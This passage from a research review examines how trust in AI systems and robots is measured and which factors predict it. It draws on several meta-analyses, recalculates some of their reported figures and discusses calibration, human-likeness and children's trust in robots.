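- **Perceived risk:** "The AI is deceptive."

The four-factor model fitted the new sample well (RMSEA = 0.055, CFI = 0.956). Affective and competence trust were related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.59, which supports the distinction many definitions make between them. Perceived risk seems much the same as distrust on the Jian scale. It was strongly related to competence trust (absolute correlation 0.60) but only weakly to affective trust (0.27), so how close people feel to an AI has little to do with whether they suspect it.

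Some items are doubtful measures of trust. For example, a person could agree with "I like using AI for chatting to relax" without believing anything the chatbot says.

The reliability figures also have a problem. The paper reports an omega (an alternative to alpha that makes fewer assumptions) of 0.969 for the five benevolence and integrity items, but its own figures for those items imply about 0.81. The published number matches the result for all 22 items together, so the column seems to be a running total. An omega of 0.81 is still respectable and agrees with the paper's alpha for that factor, but 0.969 would have meant almost no measurement error.

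Sun and colleagues found that the questionnaire mostly works the same way in China and the United States. However, Chinese and American users with the same underlying trust tended to answer some items differently. Part of any gap between the two countries' average scores could therefore come from how people respond to those items rather than from a difference in trust.

Few questionnaires cover feelings as thoroughly as this one. Of the 45 questionnaire studies in Aquilino and colleagues' review, 43 measured at least one cognitive attribute, such as reliability, but only 24 measured an affective one, such as care. When reviews combine such studies, "trust" will mostly mean a judgement of competence.

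### Watching what people do

People can give a high rating without risking anything, so some researchers look at decisions instead. For systems that give advice, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. But agreement can greatly overstate the AI's influence.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, sees the AI's answers and then gives her final verdicts. Her first answers match the AI's on 70 scans. On the other 30, she keeps her own answer 18 times and switches to the AI's 12 times. Her final agreement with the AI is 82%, which suggests high trust, but she chose its answer over her own in only 40% of the cases where they differed. Mehrotra and colleagues found that some researchers count these switches, usually alongside agreement.

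For other systems, researchers can use different measures, such as whether a driver takes back control from an automated vehicle or how many tasks a person hands over to a robot. In one study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, people chose how many road images to give to an automated pothole inspector.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a trust game, a method from economics. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to an AI, and the number sent was the measure of trust. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI then chose how many to return. For example, a participant who sends 60 keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. The participant finishes with 130 if the AI returns 90, but only 40 if it returns nothing.

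Participants can lose money in the game, so it comes closer than a questionnaire to what Mayer and colleagues meant by vulnerability. But the result depends on whether people expect the AI to share points, which has no bearing on whether its health information is correct. The experimenters also told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which in a single round would mean returning nothing. A participant who believed this would therefore send nothing, however much they trusted the AI's answers. Those who did send points may have disbelieved the instructions or enjoyed a gamble. The same participants also rated how much they trusted the AI and whether they trusted its information to be correct, and those ratings need not match the points they sent.

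Behavioural measures can also be less realistic than they sound. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* includes seven studies with such measures. In five of them, people made decisions about hypothetical scenarios or static representations and never interacted with a robot or avatar.

### Bodily signals and interviews

Bodily signals are appealing because people can't easily fake them and researchers can record them without interrupting the task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) lists heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and brain activity as possible measures, but says they are hard to interpret because their relationship to trust is complex. A racing heart, for example, may mean distrust or excitement. The study itself used a 14-item questionnaire, which participants completed at five points in the experiment.

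*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) did record such signals. Participants in a laboratory read health information from humans and AI, and the researchers varied both the actual source and the label. Skin temperature and heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats changes) differed with the label. The label evidently affected people's bodies, but it may have made them curious or careful without changing their trust. To use skin temperature as a measure of trust, researchers would have to show that it changes in the people whose trust changes, and that curiosity doesn't have the same effect.

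Interviews are better for finding out what people mean. An interviewer can ask the patient with the mole app whether she trusts the app or the hospital that offers it, while a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't show which she had in mind. Interviews also let the students who trusted their instructors more than AI explain why they often asked the AI anyway. Six of the 23 studies reviewed by Bach and colleagues used interviews, focus groups or similar methods. But interviews tend to involve few people, and they don't produce effect sizes, so a meta-analysis can't include them.

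### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Mehrotra and colleagues describe several studies in which ratings and behaviour diverged. In an experiment Bauhs and Cooke presented in 1994, information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a more recent study, measuring people's reliance on an AI produced different results from asking them to rate their trust in it. The cross-cultural study of AI moral advisers found a similar mismatch. These examples show that the gap exists, but not how large it usually is.

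We should expect some gap between trust ratings and reliance, because reliance depends on more than trust. People also tend to rate a system in general but decide whether to rely on it case by case. A user may rate a chatbot highly and still reject its answer on a subject she knows well.

Measurement error widens the gap further. Reliability can be thought of as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being random error. Random error makes scores more spread out, but it doesn't make two sets of scores move together. A correlation is the degree to which two sets move together divided by their spreads, so error shrinks it:

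observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and following advice is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.70. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.75, so the observed correlation would be about 0.37. By the usual benchmarks, that is a medium correlation, while 0.50 is a large one. Even if trust and behaviour were perfectly correlated, a study with these measures would find a correlation of only about 0.75.

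A single decision is probably a noisier measure than a long series of them. If one round of a trust game had a reliability of 0.40, the same true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.28, and a researcher might conclude that trust has little to do with behaviour. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but they need to know both. With only one decision per person, they can't check how consistent each person's decisions are.

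Correcting for random error changes Scharowski and colleagues' correlation between trust and distrust from −0.70 to −0.77, given reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.88. Exact opposites would correlate at −1, so random error is not the main reason the two fell short of that. The correction doesn't remove the effect of a respondent's habit of picking high numbers, because that habit isn't random.

Non-random errors can also make a correlation look stronger than the true relation. If people rate both a robot's reliability and their trust in it on the same form, a good mood can raise both ratings. So a meta-analysis may find that an antecedent correlates strongly with trust in questionnaire studies but weakly in behavioural studies, even if the true relation is the same in both.

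### A high score is not a good result in itself

Suppose two users of different AI systems each rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7. The first user's system is right 95% of the time and the second's is right 60% of the time. If both users accept every answer, the first accepts 5 errors in every 100 answers and the second accepts 40. A study that used only the ratings would treat both cases as equally successful. If 5.5 means the same thing to both users, at least one user's trust is poorly calibrated to their system's accuracy, but we can't tell which from the ratings because nobody knows what accuracy a 5.5 stands for.

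One solution is to ask people how accurate they think a system is, since their estimate can be compared directly with its actual accuracy. For example, an estimate of 90% would be too high for a system that is right 60% of the time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) asked lay people to estimate the accuracy of an AI system for detecting skin cancer and to rate their trust in it, then compared these answers with the system's actual performance.

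Researchers disagree about what makes trust appropriate. Some of the papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review define appropriate trust as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it actually performs. Others focus on "warranted" trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. A shopper who trusts an honest website because of its polished design has appropriate trust under the first definition, but that trust isn't warranted. Still others define appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

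Mehrotra and colleagues sort the definitions into beliefs, intentions and actions. They reserve "appropriate trust" for beliefs that match the system's actual trustworthiness. In their example, Mary doubts her new GPS but plans to use it on an unfamiliar route because it is better than nothing. Its directions turn out to be accurate. She was right to plan on using it, but her trust was too low because she underestimated its accuracy.

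Researchers using ratings most often test calibration by changing the system's reliability and checking whether trust ratings change with it. In one experiment by de Visser and colleagues, the same participants used a system as its reliability fell from 100% to 67%, 50% and 0%. If their ratings fall too, they are responding to performance. But this shows only that trust moved in the right direction. Someone whose rating drops from 3 to 2 out of 7 when a perfect system gets slightly worse may have trusted it too little all along.

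Many researchers who measure appropriate trust through behaviour count how often people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. One paper in the review concedes that this is "effectively participants' final decision accuracy", which is a serious weakness. If a task has two possible answers and an AI is right 80% of the time, a beginner who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best to follow them all, and scores 80%. An expert who is right 95% of the time scores 95% even if she never looks at the AI's answers. The measure would therefore rate her trust as more appropriate than the beginner's, even though she ignores the AI.

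Some studies avoid this by working out the ideal behaviour in advance, such as how many tasks a person should hand over to an AI of known reliability, and measuring how far people depart from it. A simpler solution is to record each person's answer before they see the AI's. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the two differ, and count how often the person switched when the AI was right and kept their own answer when it was wrong.

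## Which antecedents recur across the reviews?

Most reviews find that people trust a system more when it performs well, and several find the same when it seems human-like. But the reviews disagree about whether the system or its user matters more. In 2011 Hancock and colleagues concluded that trust in a robot depends mainly on the robot, while in 2022 Bach and colleagues concluded that user characteristics matter most. Much of the disagreement arises because Hancock's team averaged effect sizes, while Bach's counted articles.

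### Robots in 2011

Hancock and colleagues averaged the results of correlational and experimental studies separately. They split the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, proximity and how human it looks. The table gives their averages, with the number of studies in brackets. The last column converts d to r, assuming groups of equal size, to put both sets of results on one scale.

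| Factors | Average r | Average d | d converted to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) | 0.33 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) | 0.23 |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) | −0.01 |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) | 0.23 |

Performance has the highest average in both the correlational studies and the experiments, and the two figures are nearly equal once they are on the same scale. Attributes had almost no relation with trust in the correlational studies but a clear effect in the experiments. This could be because experimenters can choose a big contrast, such as a robot in the room against a robot on a screen, while people in a correlational study may all be judging very similar robots.

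The table's figures for performance rest on thin evidence. The d of 0.71 comes from only two experiments, although their results are close (0.71 and 0.74). The r of 0.34 is an average of five studies whose results vary widely. The paper gives this average a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.25 to 0.43. But the interval seems to allow only for sampling error, which explained just 3% of the variance among the five results, when the paper's convention requires 75%.

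An interval that also allowed for the differences between studies would be far wider. The paper puts the variance of the five correlations at 0.43, so their standard deviation is √0.43 ≈ 0.66. Dividing by the square root of the number of studies gives the average a standard error of 0.66 / √5 ≈ 0.29. For five studies, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side:

0.34 ± 2.78 × 0.29 = −0.47 to 1.15

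A correlation can't exceed 1, so these five studies alone hardly narrow down the answer. People probably do trust reliable robots more, but the two experiments are better evidence for this than the correlations.

The evidence on human factors was even poorer. Two experiments covered them, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88 and an average of −0.02. One of these figures may be a misprint, because if the average weights studies by their number of participants, as is usual, the second study can have had only about seven of the 202 people. In the correlational studies, the interval for human factors ran from 0.00 to 0.19. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, and list many that researchers had barely studied, including training, self-confidence, workload, personality and the propensity to trust.

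The paper is also inconsistent about environmental factors, such as teamwork and the type of task. In the text, their interval in the correlational studies includes zero, but in the table it runs from 0.02 to 0.20. This matters little in practice, because an average of 0.11 is small either way.

### From robots to automation and AI

Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) extended the analysis from robots to all automation. It used 164 effect sizes from 30 studies that compared groups and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

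Human factors had a much larger average effect this time. In the group comparisons it was g = 0.49, almost as large as the 0.53 for factors relating to the automation. (g is d with a correction for small samples.) Converted to r, these are 0.24 and 0.26. The near-zero figure for robots in 2011 therefore seems to have reflected a shortage of studies more than a lack of influence, although the wider range of systems may explain some of the change. In the correlational studies, the average correlation with trust was still much higher for automation factors (0.41) than for human factors (0.16).

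A comparison between groups isn't always an experiment, especially for human factors. Researchers can randomly assign training but not age, so if older and younger users differ in trust, the cause may be their experience with technology, their health or their reason for using the system.

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 analysis. It kept the three categories of human, robot and context, and found individual factors in each that significantly influence trust, so human factors are now among the antecedents for robots too. This shows that each category contains something that matters, which would also be true of many other ways of dividing up the same factors. The paper's conclusion that the results validate the three categories is therefore too strong.

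Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same three categories to 65 articles about AI. Every category significantly predicted trust, as did many individual antecedents, including reliability and anthropomorphism. They also tested whether the results differed between chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body.

"Significant" means an average is too far from zero for chance to be a good explanation. It doesn't mean the effect is large, and two significant categories can differ greatly in strength. Kaplan and colleagues showed that trust in AI depends on more than performance, since some of the factors they found significant have nothing to do with how well the AI works.

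This makes trust harder to calibrate, because a designer who makes an AI more human-like without making it more accurate may raise trust beyond what its accuracy justifies. The paper presents its findings as a way for designers to raise or lower trust as they require. In *Trust in AI*, a presentation based on the same meta-analysis, Hancock (2021) warned more bluntly that the model could increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

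The presentation also called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", with context and human–AI teamwork perhaps the most neglected areas. The meta-analysis excluded studies of vulnerable groups, such as medical populations and people under 18, so its results may not hold for patients, who have an unusually large stake in whether a medical AI is right.

### Yu's larger meta-analysis

The meta-analysis in Yu's (2025) *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* is larger, with 592 effect sizes from 120 studies in 104 articles. The search covered seven databases and ended in April 2023. The meta-analysis doesn't discuss generative AI, so although it is recent, its evidence is mostly about older systems. Yu left out another 67 articles, about two in five of those otherwise eligible, because they didn't report results that could be converted to a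 correlation. Nobody knows whether their results were similar.

Two researchers independently classified 30% of the articles. Their agreement averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 on the same scale for the researchers who classified AI-ethics papers. The table shows some of the average correlations with trust.

| Antecedent | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 8 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
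| Attitude towards technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 23 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 68 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Experience with AI | 24 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Gender (positive if women trust more) | 17 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
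| Age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Social influence here means the user's impression that people important to them think they should use the AI. Transparency covers explanations of how the AI works and openness about its rules.

These figures include a correction for measurement error. Yu treated behaviour, single questions and experimental conditions as perfectly reliable, so the correction mainly raises results from longer questionnaires. For example, it raises the figure for attitude towards technology from 0.58 to 0.65, but the figure for performance only from 0.23 to 0.24.

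Anthropomorphism ranks above performance, the reverse of the order for robots in 2011. This ranking doesn't show that designers should make an AI more humanlike before reducing its errors, because the two intervals overlap and anthropomorphism falls to 0.28 when Yu removes one unusual study. Some of the other categories could also count as performance. For example, the thesis treats information quality as a separate category, although an AI that gives precise, useful information is performing well.

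### Performance and perceived ability

Performance has a correlation of 0.24 with trust, while perceived ability has one of 0.70. The two sound like the same thing, but users often can't tell how accurate a system is. Suppose that accuracy affects trust only by changing how able people think the AI is. The correlation between accuracy and trust would then be the product of two others:

accuracy with trust = (accuracy with perceived ability) × (perceived ability with trust)

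With Yu's figures, 0.24 = a × 0.70, so the correlation between accuracy and perceived ability (a) would be about 0.34. That is plausible for users who have few chances to check the AI's answers. The calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different studies and the performance category includes some ratings by users, such as how useful they find the AI. But it shows that a modest figure for performance and a high one for perceived ability can both be right.

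The result also fits Mayer and colleagues' model, in which perceived ability, benevolence and integrity all contribute to trust. Benevolence averaged 0.27 and integrity 0.20, so ability was by far the strongest of the three. However, researchers who measured trust with a questionnaire about competence would almost automatically have found a high correlation between perceived ability and trust.

Attitudes have the same problem, because Yu's category of attitudes towards AI, which averaged 0.25, includes general trust in AI. People who trust AI in general tend to trust a particular AI, but that doesn't explain much about where the trust came from.

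### How much the results vary

An average of 0.24 for performance doesn't mean that the correlation is about 0.24 everywhere. Yu also gives an 80% credibility interval, which describes how much the true correlation varies between settings. (A confidence interval describes how precisely we know the average.) The standard deviation of the true correlations is 0.25, and 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its average:

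0.24 ± 1.28 × 0.25 = −0.08 to 0.56

On these figures, the correlation would be zero or negative in about one setting in six. Users in at least some of those settings probably care whether the AI works, but they may have been unable to notice its errors. Differences in method presumably also explain some of the variation between settings.

Transparency's correlation with trust varies almost as much, with a credibility interval of 0.01 to 0.51. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of explainability alone, also found a correlation with trust that varied widely between studies. It counts trust that comes from empowering users together with trust that a designer instils by presenting selective data, so its positive result doesn't show that explanations help people to trust the right systems.

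Yu checked for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find nothing to stay unpublished, which would make the averages too high. The main test found no clear sign of it. (The thesis reports z = −0.17 and p = 0.086, which can't both be right because a p of 0.086 corresponds to a z of about −1.72, but neither is significant at the 5% level.) The test pools effects as different as those of age and social influence, so it is only weak evidence that the average for any one antecedent is unbiased.

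### Surveys and experiments

Some antecedents are much more strongly associated with trust in correlational studies than in experiments. For performance, the average association was 0.36 in the correlational studies in Yu's review and 0.15 in the experiments. For transparency, the averages were 0.47 and 0.25, although only five correlational studies measured it.

We should expect surveys to find a stronger link between an AI's perceived accuracy and trust in it, because existing trust or a good mood can raise both ratings. Randomly assigning participants to an accurate or inaccurate AI removes both problems. But experiments can understate the effect if the two versions barely differ in accuracy, or if participants use the AI for only ten minutes and never discover its errors.

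The difference between the two kinds of study is uncertain for performance. Yu calls it significant in the thesis because the intervals don't overlap (0.25 to 0.47 and 0.09 to 0.20). But Yu also formally tested whether study design predicts the size of the effect, and for performance the result was not significant (F = 0.27).

The gap is larger for experience with AI (0.47 against 0.09), and here the formal test confirms the difference. Random assignment can't explain it, because experimenters rarely assign people to have years of experience; they ask about it, as surveys do. The two sets of studies must differ in some other way, such as the systems tested or the people recruited.

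The way researchers measured trust may also matter. The average association between performance and trust was 0.28 when studies measured trust as an attitude and 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour. Behaviour may be a noisier measure or depend on more than trust, which would explain the gap, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

Very little of this research examines whether more trust is a good thing. Yu found only four results on how trust relates to people's performance at a task with an AI, and the average correlation was −0.38. In one of the experiments, people chose ingredients for healthy meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more followed more of its wrong suggestions and did worse. Four results from two articles are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat the factors at the top of the table as things to maximise.

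### Reviews that count studies

Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies that counts how many examined each antecedent. Capability was the most studied, with 92, followed by anthropomorphism (67), individual factors such as demographics (47) and explainability (41). The review also counts 37 studies of privacy risk, 35 of personality, 34 of ease of use, 32 of transparency and 21 of social influence.

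The order depends on how finely the reviewers divided the antecedents. Explainability and transparency are separate entries, although the review defines both partly by how well users can understand the system. Together they would have up to 73 studies and overtake anthropomorphism. Users appear under even more headings:

- individual factors (47)
- personality (35)
- confidence in one's own ability to use AI (23)
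- experience (15)
- attitude (9)

That adds up to 129, compared with 92 for capability. The number of distinct studies would be lower, because one study can examine both personality and experience. Still, whether system or user factors rank first depends on which headings the reader combines.

### Recounting the user's lead

Bach and colleagues report that 22 of the 23 articles they reviewed identified user characteristics as an influence on trust, 12 identified technical and design features, and eight identified socio-ethical considerations. They conclude from these counts that user characteristics dominate.

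The paper's count of 22 articles for user characteristics doesn't match its own table, which marks the factors that each article identified. Only 16 articles are marked for any user characteristic, and the passage that discusses these characteristics cites the same 16. Twelve are marked for technical features, as the paper says. User characteristics are therefore still identified more often, but by 16 articles to 12 rather than 22 to 12.

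The mistake probably comes from adding up subgroups. The paper divides user characteristics into inherent ones (such as personality), acquired ones (such as experience), attitudes, and external variables (such as time spent with the system). The table has 3, 3, 10 and 5 ticks in these columns, a total of 21. The text gives 3, 4, 10 and 6, a total of 23. Neither total is the number of articles, because some articles have ticks in more than one column. An article on voice assistants, for instance, has ticks in three.

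A bigger issue is that the reviews differ on what counts as a user characteristic. Bach and colleagues include a subgroup for attitudes, which covers how credible, easy to use, honest and transparent the user thinks the system is. They can therefore count "this app seems reliable" as a fact about the user, whereas Hancock and colleagues listed reliability as a characteristic of the robot.

Nine of the 16 articles counted under user characteristics are there only because of attitudes. Without attitudes, seven articles would include user characteristics and 12 would include technical features, so technical features would rank first. Removing all attitudes goes too far, since some, such as a person's readiness to work with AI, do belong to the user. But the ranking isn't very meaningful if it can reverse depending on whether an attitude like "it seems reliable" is classed under the user or the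 system.

Going by the paper's descriptions, four articles concern human-like features, four concern explanations or information about the AI, and four concern how reliably or correctly the system works, so the number of articles doesn't clearly separate these technical features either.

### What a tick leaves out

Every article in a count carries the same weight. The studies in Bach and colleagues' review had between 21 and 3,423 participants, and three of the 23 articles are literature reviews. Glikson and Woolley's review of the research on trust in AI therefore counts once towards technical features, the same as a study in which researchers consulted 21 paediatric staff about how to display explanations.

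A tick also doesn't show how strong an influence is. The review reports one study in which women trusted an AI more than men did, and another in which people without a college education trusted it less. Each counts as evidence that user characteristics influence trust. But Yu found that the average correlation with trust was 0.04 for gender across 17 studies and 0.01 for education across eight. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measurements have in common, so gender would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in trust.

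Personality is a similar case. One study in Bach and colleagues' review found the highest trust among people low in openness, who prefer routine and convention, followed by people low in conscientiousness. Yu's averages are close to zero, at 0.04 for openness and −0.05 for conscientiousness. The effect could be real in the original study, but it isn't a good guide to AI users in general.

In the 2011 robot studies, counting the studies ranks the factors differently from averaging their correlations. Eight correlational studies covered robot factors, seven covered human factors and four covered environmental factors, so robot and human factors look nearly equal by count. But the average correlation was 0.24 for robot factors, more than twice the 0.09 for human factors. Environmental factors averaged 0.11, slightly above human factors.

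In Yu's table, age has almost no relation to trust on average across 22 studies, while social influence has a strong relation across nine. Age is reported more often partly because nearly every questionnaire asks for it, so researchers can analyse it even in studies of something else.

All five of the thesis's average correlations above 0.45 are based on fewer than ten studies. Researchers may have paid too little attention to some strong antecedents, but averages from a handful of studies are also more likely to be extreme by chance. Several of these antecedents, such as perceived ability, attitude and social influence, are measured by users' own ratings, which tend to give higher correlations than experiments.

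### Few studies and no effect

When few studies have examined an antecedent, even a strong average may not be significant. Yu found an average correlation of 0.51 between trust and users' ability to understand an AI's output, from three studies. Their results had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error is 0.26 / √3 ≈ 0.15. With three studies, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average:

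0.51 ± 4.30 × 0.15 = −0.14 to 1.16

This interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant. With the same average and spread from 66 studies, the interval would be about 0.45 to 0.57, and understanding would be among the best-supported antecedents in the table. Experience with technology has a correlation of only 0.09, which is significant because its four studies happened to report similar values. A reader who looked only for significance would keep experience with technology and discard understanding, even though understanding may be a strong antecedent.

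The interval for age runs from −0.07 to 0.04, which rules out all but a tiny average correlation with trust, whereas the interval for understanding is hardly evidence of anything. Age could still matter in particular settings if, for example, older people trust one kind of system more and another less.

Pooled effects depend on which comparisons researchers chose. An experiment that compares an AI that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time will probably find a bigger effect of performance than one that compares 95% with 90%. If researchers tend to test obvious differences in appearance and subtle differences in accuracy, appearance will look more important. An antecedent may therefore matter more or less in a given product than it did on average in the studies.

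### The antecedents that recur

Performance has the broadest support, from both experiments and surveys. Human-likeness recurs nearly as often, but its effect was inconsistent in the early robot studies. Among user factors, experience and attitudes have more support than age or gender, which predict trust very little. Social influence needs more research. The table's counts from Bach and colleagues are based on the recount and the paper's descriptions of its articles.

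| Antecedent | Pooled effects | Studies in the 500-study review | Articles in Bach and colleagues (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Hancock and colleagues, 2011: r = 0.34, d = 0.71; Kaplan and colleagues: significant (reliability); Yu: 0.24 | 92 | 4 |
| Human-likeness | Hancock and colleagues, 2011: r = 0.03, d = 0.47 (all robot attributes); Kaplan and colleagues: significant; Yu: 0.32 | 67 | 4 |
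| Transparency and explanations | Yu: 0.26 | 41 for explainability, 32 for transparency | 4 |
| User factors as a whole | Hancock and colleagues, 2011: r = 0.09, d = −0.02; Schaefer and colleagues: r = 0.16, g = 0.49; Kaplan and colleagues: significant | Up to 129 | 16 |
| Experience | Yu: 0.20 (with AI) | 15 | 2 |
| Age and gender | Yu: −0.01 and 0.04 | 47, with other individual factors | 1 (gender) |
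| Social influence | Yu: 0.57 | 21 | 1 |

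## What shapes trust in robots?

Trust in a robot depends partly on its body, which moves near people and can injure them. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) quotes the robotics researcher Connor Esterwood describing a robot as "essentially an AI with a body". People working beside a robot have to predict where its arm will go, and EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, warns that workers who misjudge its next movement could collide with it.

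People also read social signals in movement, even when an object has no face. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people spontaneously attributed mental characteristics to animated triangles and circles.

Questionnaires differ in which of these reactions they capture. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two questionnaires. A general robot-trust scale includes, for example, a question about what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, while a scale for industrial robots includes one about whether the robot's movements made people uneasy. An arm that places every part correctly but swings past workers' heads would score well on the general scale and badly on the industrial one.

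### Social cues

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled studies of human-like cues such as voices, gestures and eye gaze. Their search ended in May 2020 and produced 44 effect sizes for trust, with a combined sample of 4,147. Each effect size compares a more human-like version of a system with a more machine-like one.

The average effect was small, between r = 0.14 and r = 0.17. Some studies reported only that a result was not significant. Counting those results as zero gives 0.14, which is probably too low, and leaving them out gives 0.17, which is probably too high.

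| Cue | Effect sizes | Average effect on trust (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Face and gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 |

Facial and movement cues have small to medium effects on trust, although the paper's abstract reports "medium-to-large-sized effects" from these cues. The only large effect, 0.69, is that of facial cues on social presence (the feeling of being with someone), and it comes from a single study of 24 people.

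Only two of the eight voice studies used a robot, and they account for 308 of the 1,456 participants. The others used virtual humans, computer agents and voice assistants. One of the language comparisons was between speech with and without errors, a difference closer to performance than to human-likeness. Leaving it out lowers the language average only slightly, to about 0.20.

Physical presence seems to strengthen the effect of social cues on trust, which was about 0.26 higher when the robot was in the room than when people met it virtually. Having a body, which could be an animated one on a screen, made no reliable difference to the effect. Cues also had less effect in university samples, so experiments on students may understate their effect on other people. These findings are tentative because Xu and colleagues tested seven moderators on at most 44 effect sizes.

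They also left out studies that measured trust only through behaviour, which can give the opposite result to questionnaires. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people's behaviour in a game showed more trust in a robot when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default robotic one, but their questionnaire answers showed the reverse.

### How human-likeness might raise trust

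The usual explanation is that cues such as a voice or a gesture make a robot feel like someone rather than something, a feeling called social presence. People then respond to the robot with the social habits they learned with each other, including trust. Xu and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this explanation. If cues affected trust only through social presence, their effect on trust would equal their effect on social presence multiplied by the correlation between social presence and trust.

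Cues had an average effect of 0.17 to 0.18 on presence, across 25 effect sizes. Presence alone could explain their effect of 0.14 to 0.17 on trust only if presence and trust had a correlation of at least about 0.8. That is implausibly high for two different feelings, so cues probably raise trust in other ways too. Language cues fit the theory that cues build trust through presence even less well, since they affected trust (0.22) more than presence (0.12). The figures come from partly different studies, though, and there are few of them.

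Robots can also gain trust by being predictable. A robot that looks at a part before reaching for it shows the worker where its arm is about to go. Some of the movement studies compared smooth and jerky motion, and people may trust smooth motion because they can follow it, whether or not it seems human. Whether trust comes from predictability or human likeness matters for calibration, because a glance at the right part, unlike a smile, helps the worker predict what the robot will do.

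### When human-likeness backfires

People expect a robot with ears to hear them. EU-OSHA gives the example of a social robot that has eyes and ears but can only process typed text, a mismatch that users may find irritating. In a factory, a worker who overestimates what a robot can do because of how it looks could get hurt.

Mixing human-like and machine-like features can also reduce trust. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to tell a computer agent private information if it had a human voice and a machine-like face, or the reverse. They reported more trust when voice and face matched. Adding a human voice to a plainly mechanical robot could therefore lower trust in it.

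The best-known warning about making robots human-like is the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people respond better to robots as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and people recoil. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants, but few of them used highly human-like robots, so they can't show whether people recoil at that point. The studies also measured general impressions such as likeability, and people can like a robot without depending on it.

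Xu and colleagues suggest that the uncanny valley could explain why appearance had so little effect on trust. They also suggest that people see machine-like robots as objective and reliable, which would cancel some of the benefit of a human-like shape. But if human-like looks helped in some studies and hurt in others, the results should vary a lot, and they varied barely more than sampling error would predict. Appearance may simply not matter much, though the evidence from 13 fairly small studies isn't conclusive.

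### Children

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) separates social trust from competency trust. Social trust is the belief that a robot will keep its word, and one measure is whether a child tells the robot a secret. Competency trust is the belief that the robot is capable and reliable. To measure this, researchers may have two agents give different names for an unfamiliar object and ask the child which name is right.

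The search by Stower and colleagues ended in January 2020 and found 20 studies with 52 effect sizes, 13 of which were about liking or friendship. Human-like features had no significant effect on social trust (d = 0.18, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.38). For competency trust, the result depended on the statistical model. The effect was 0.17 and not significant when they analysed competency trust alone, but −0.26 and significant when they analysed it together with social trust. They call this tentative evidence that human-like features reduce competency trust, but even that is too strong for a result that changes sign between models of much the same data.

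The finding on errors is just as fragile. In one model, children had far more competency trust in robots that made mistakes (d = 1.80), but in the other the effect was 0.20 and not significant. Only three effect sizes contributed to the finding. One study in the review found, more intuitively, that a robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint.

The meaning of "human-like" is also unclear here. Stower and colleagues counted making mistakes as a human-like feature, and when a study compared a robot with a person, they counted the person as the human-like version. Half of the 14 effects in the social-trust analysis came from comparisons with a person, which don't show whether a robot should have a friendlier face.

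Most of the studies were too small to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.18. By the paper's calculation, a typical study had about an 11% chance of doing so. To have an 80% chance, a study comparing two groups would need 491 children in each.

### Vulnerability and physical risk

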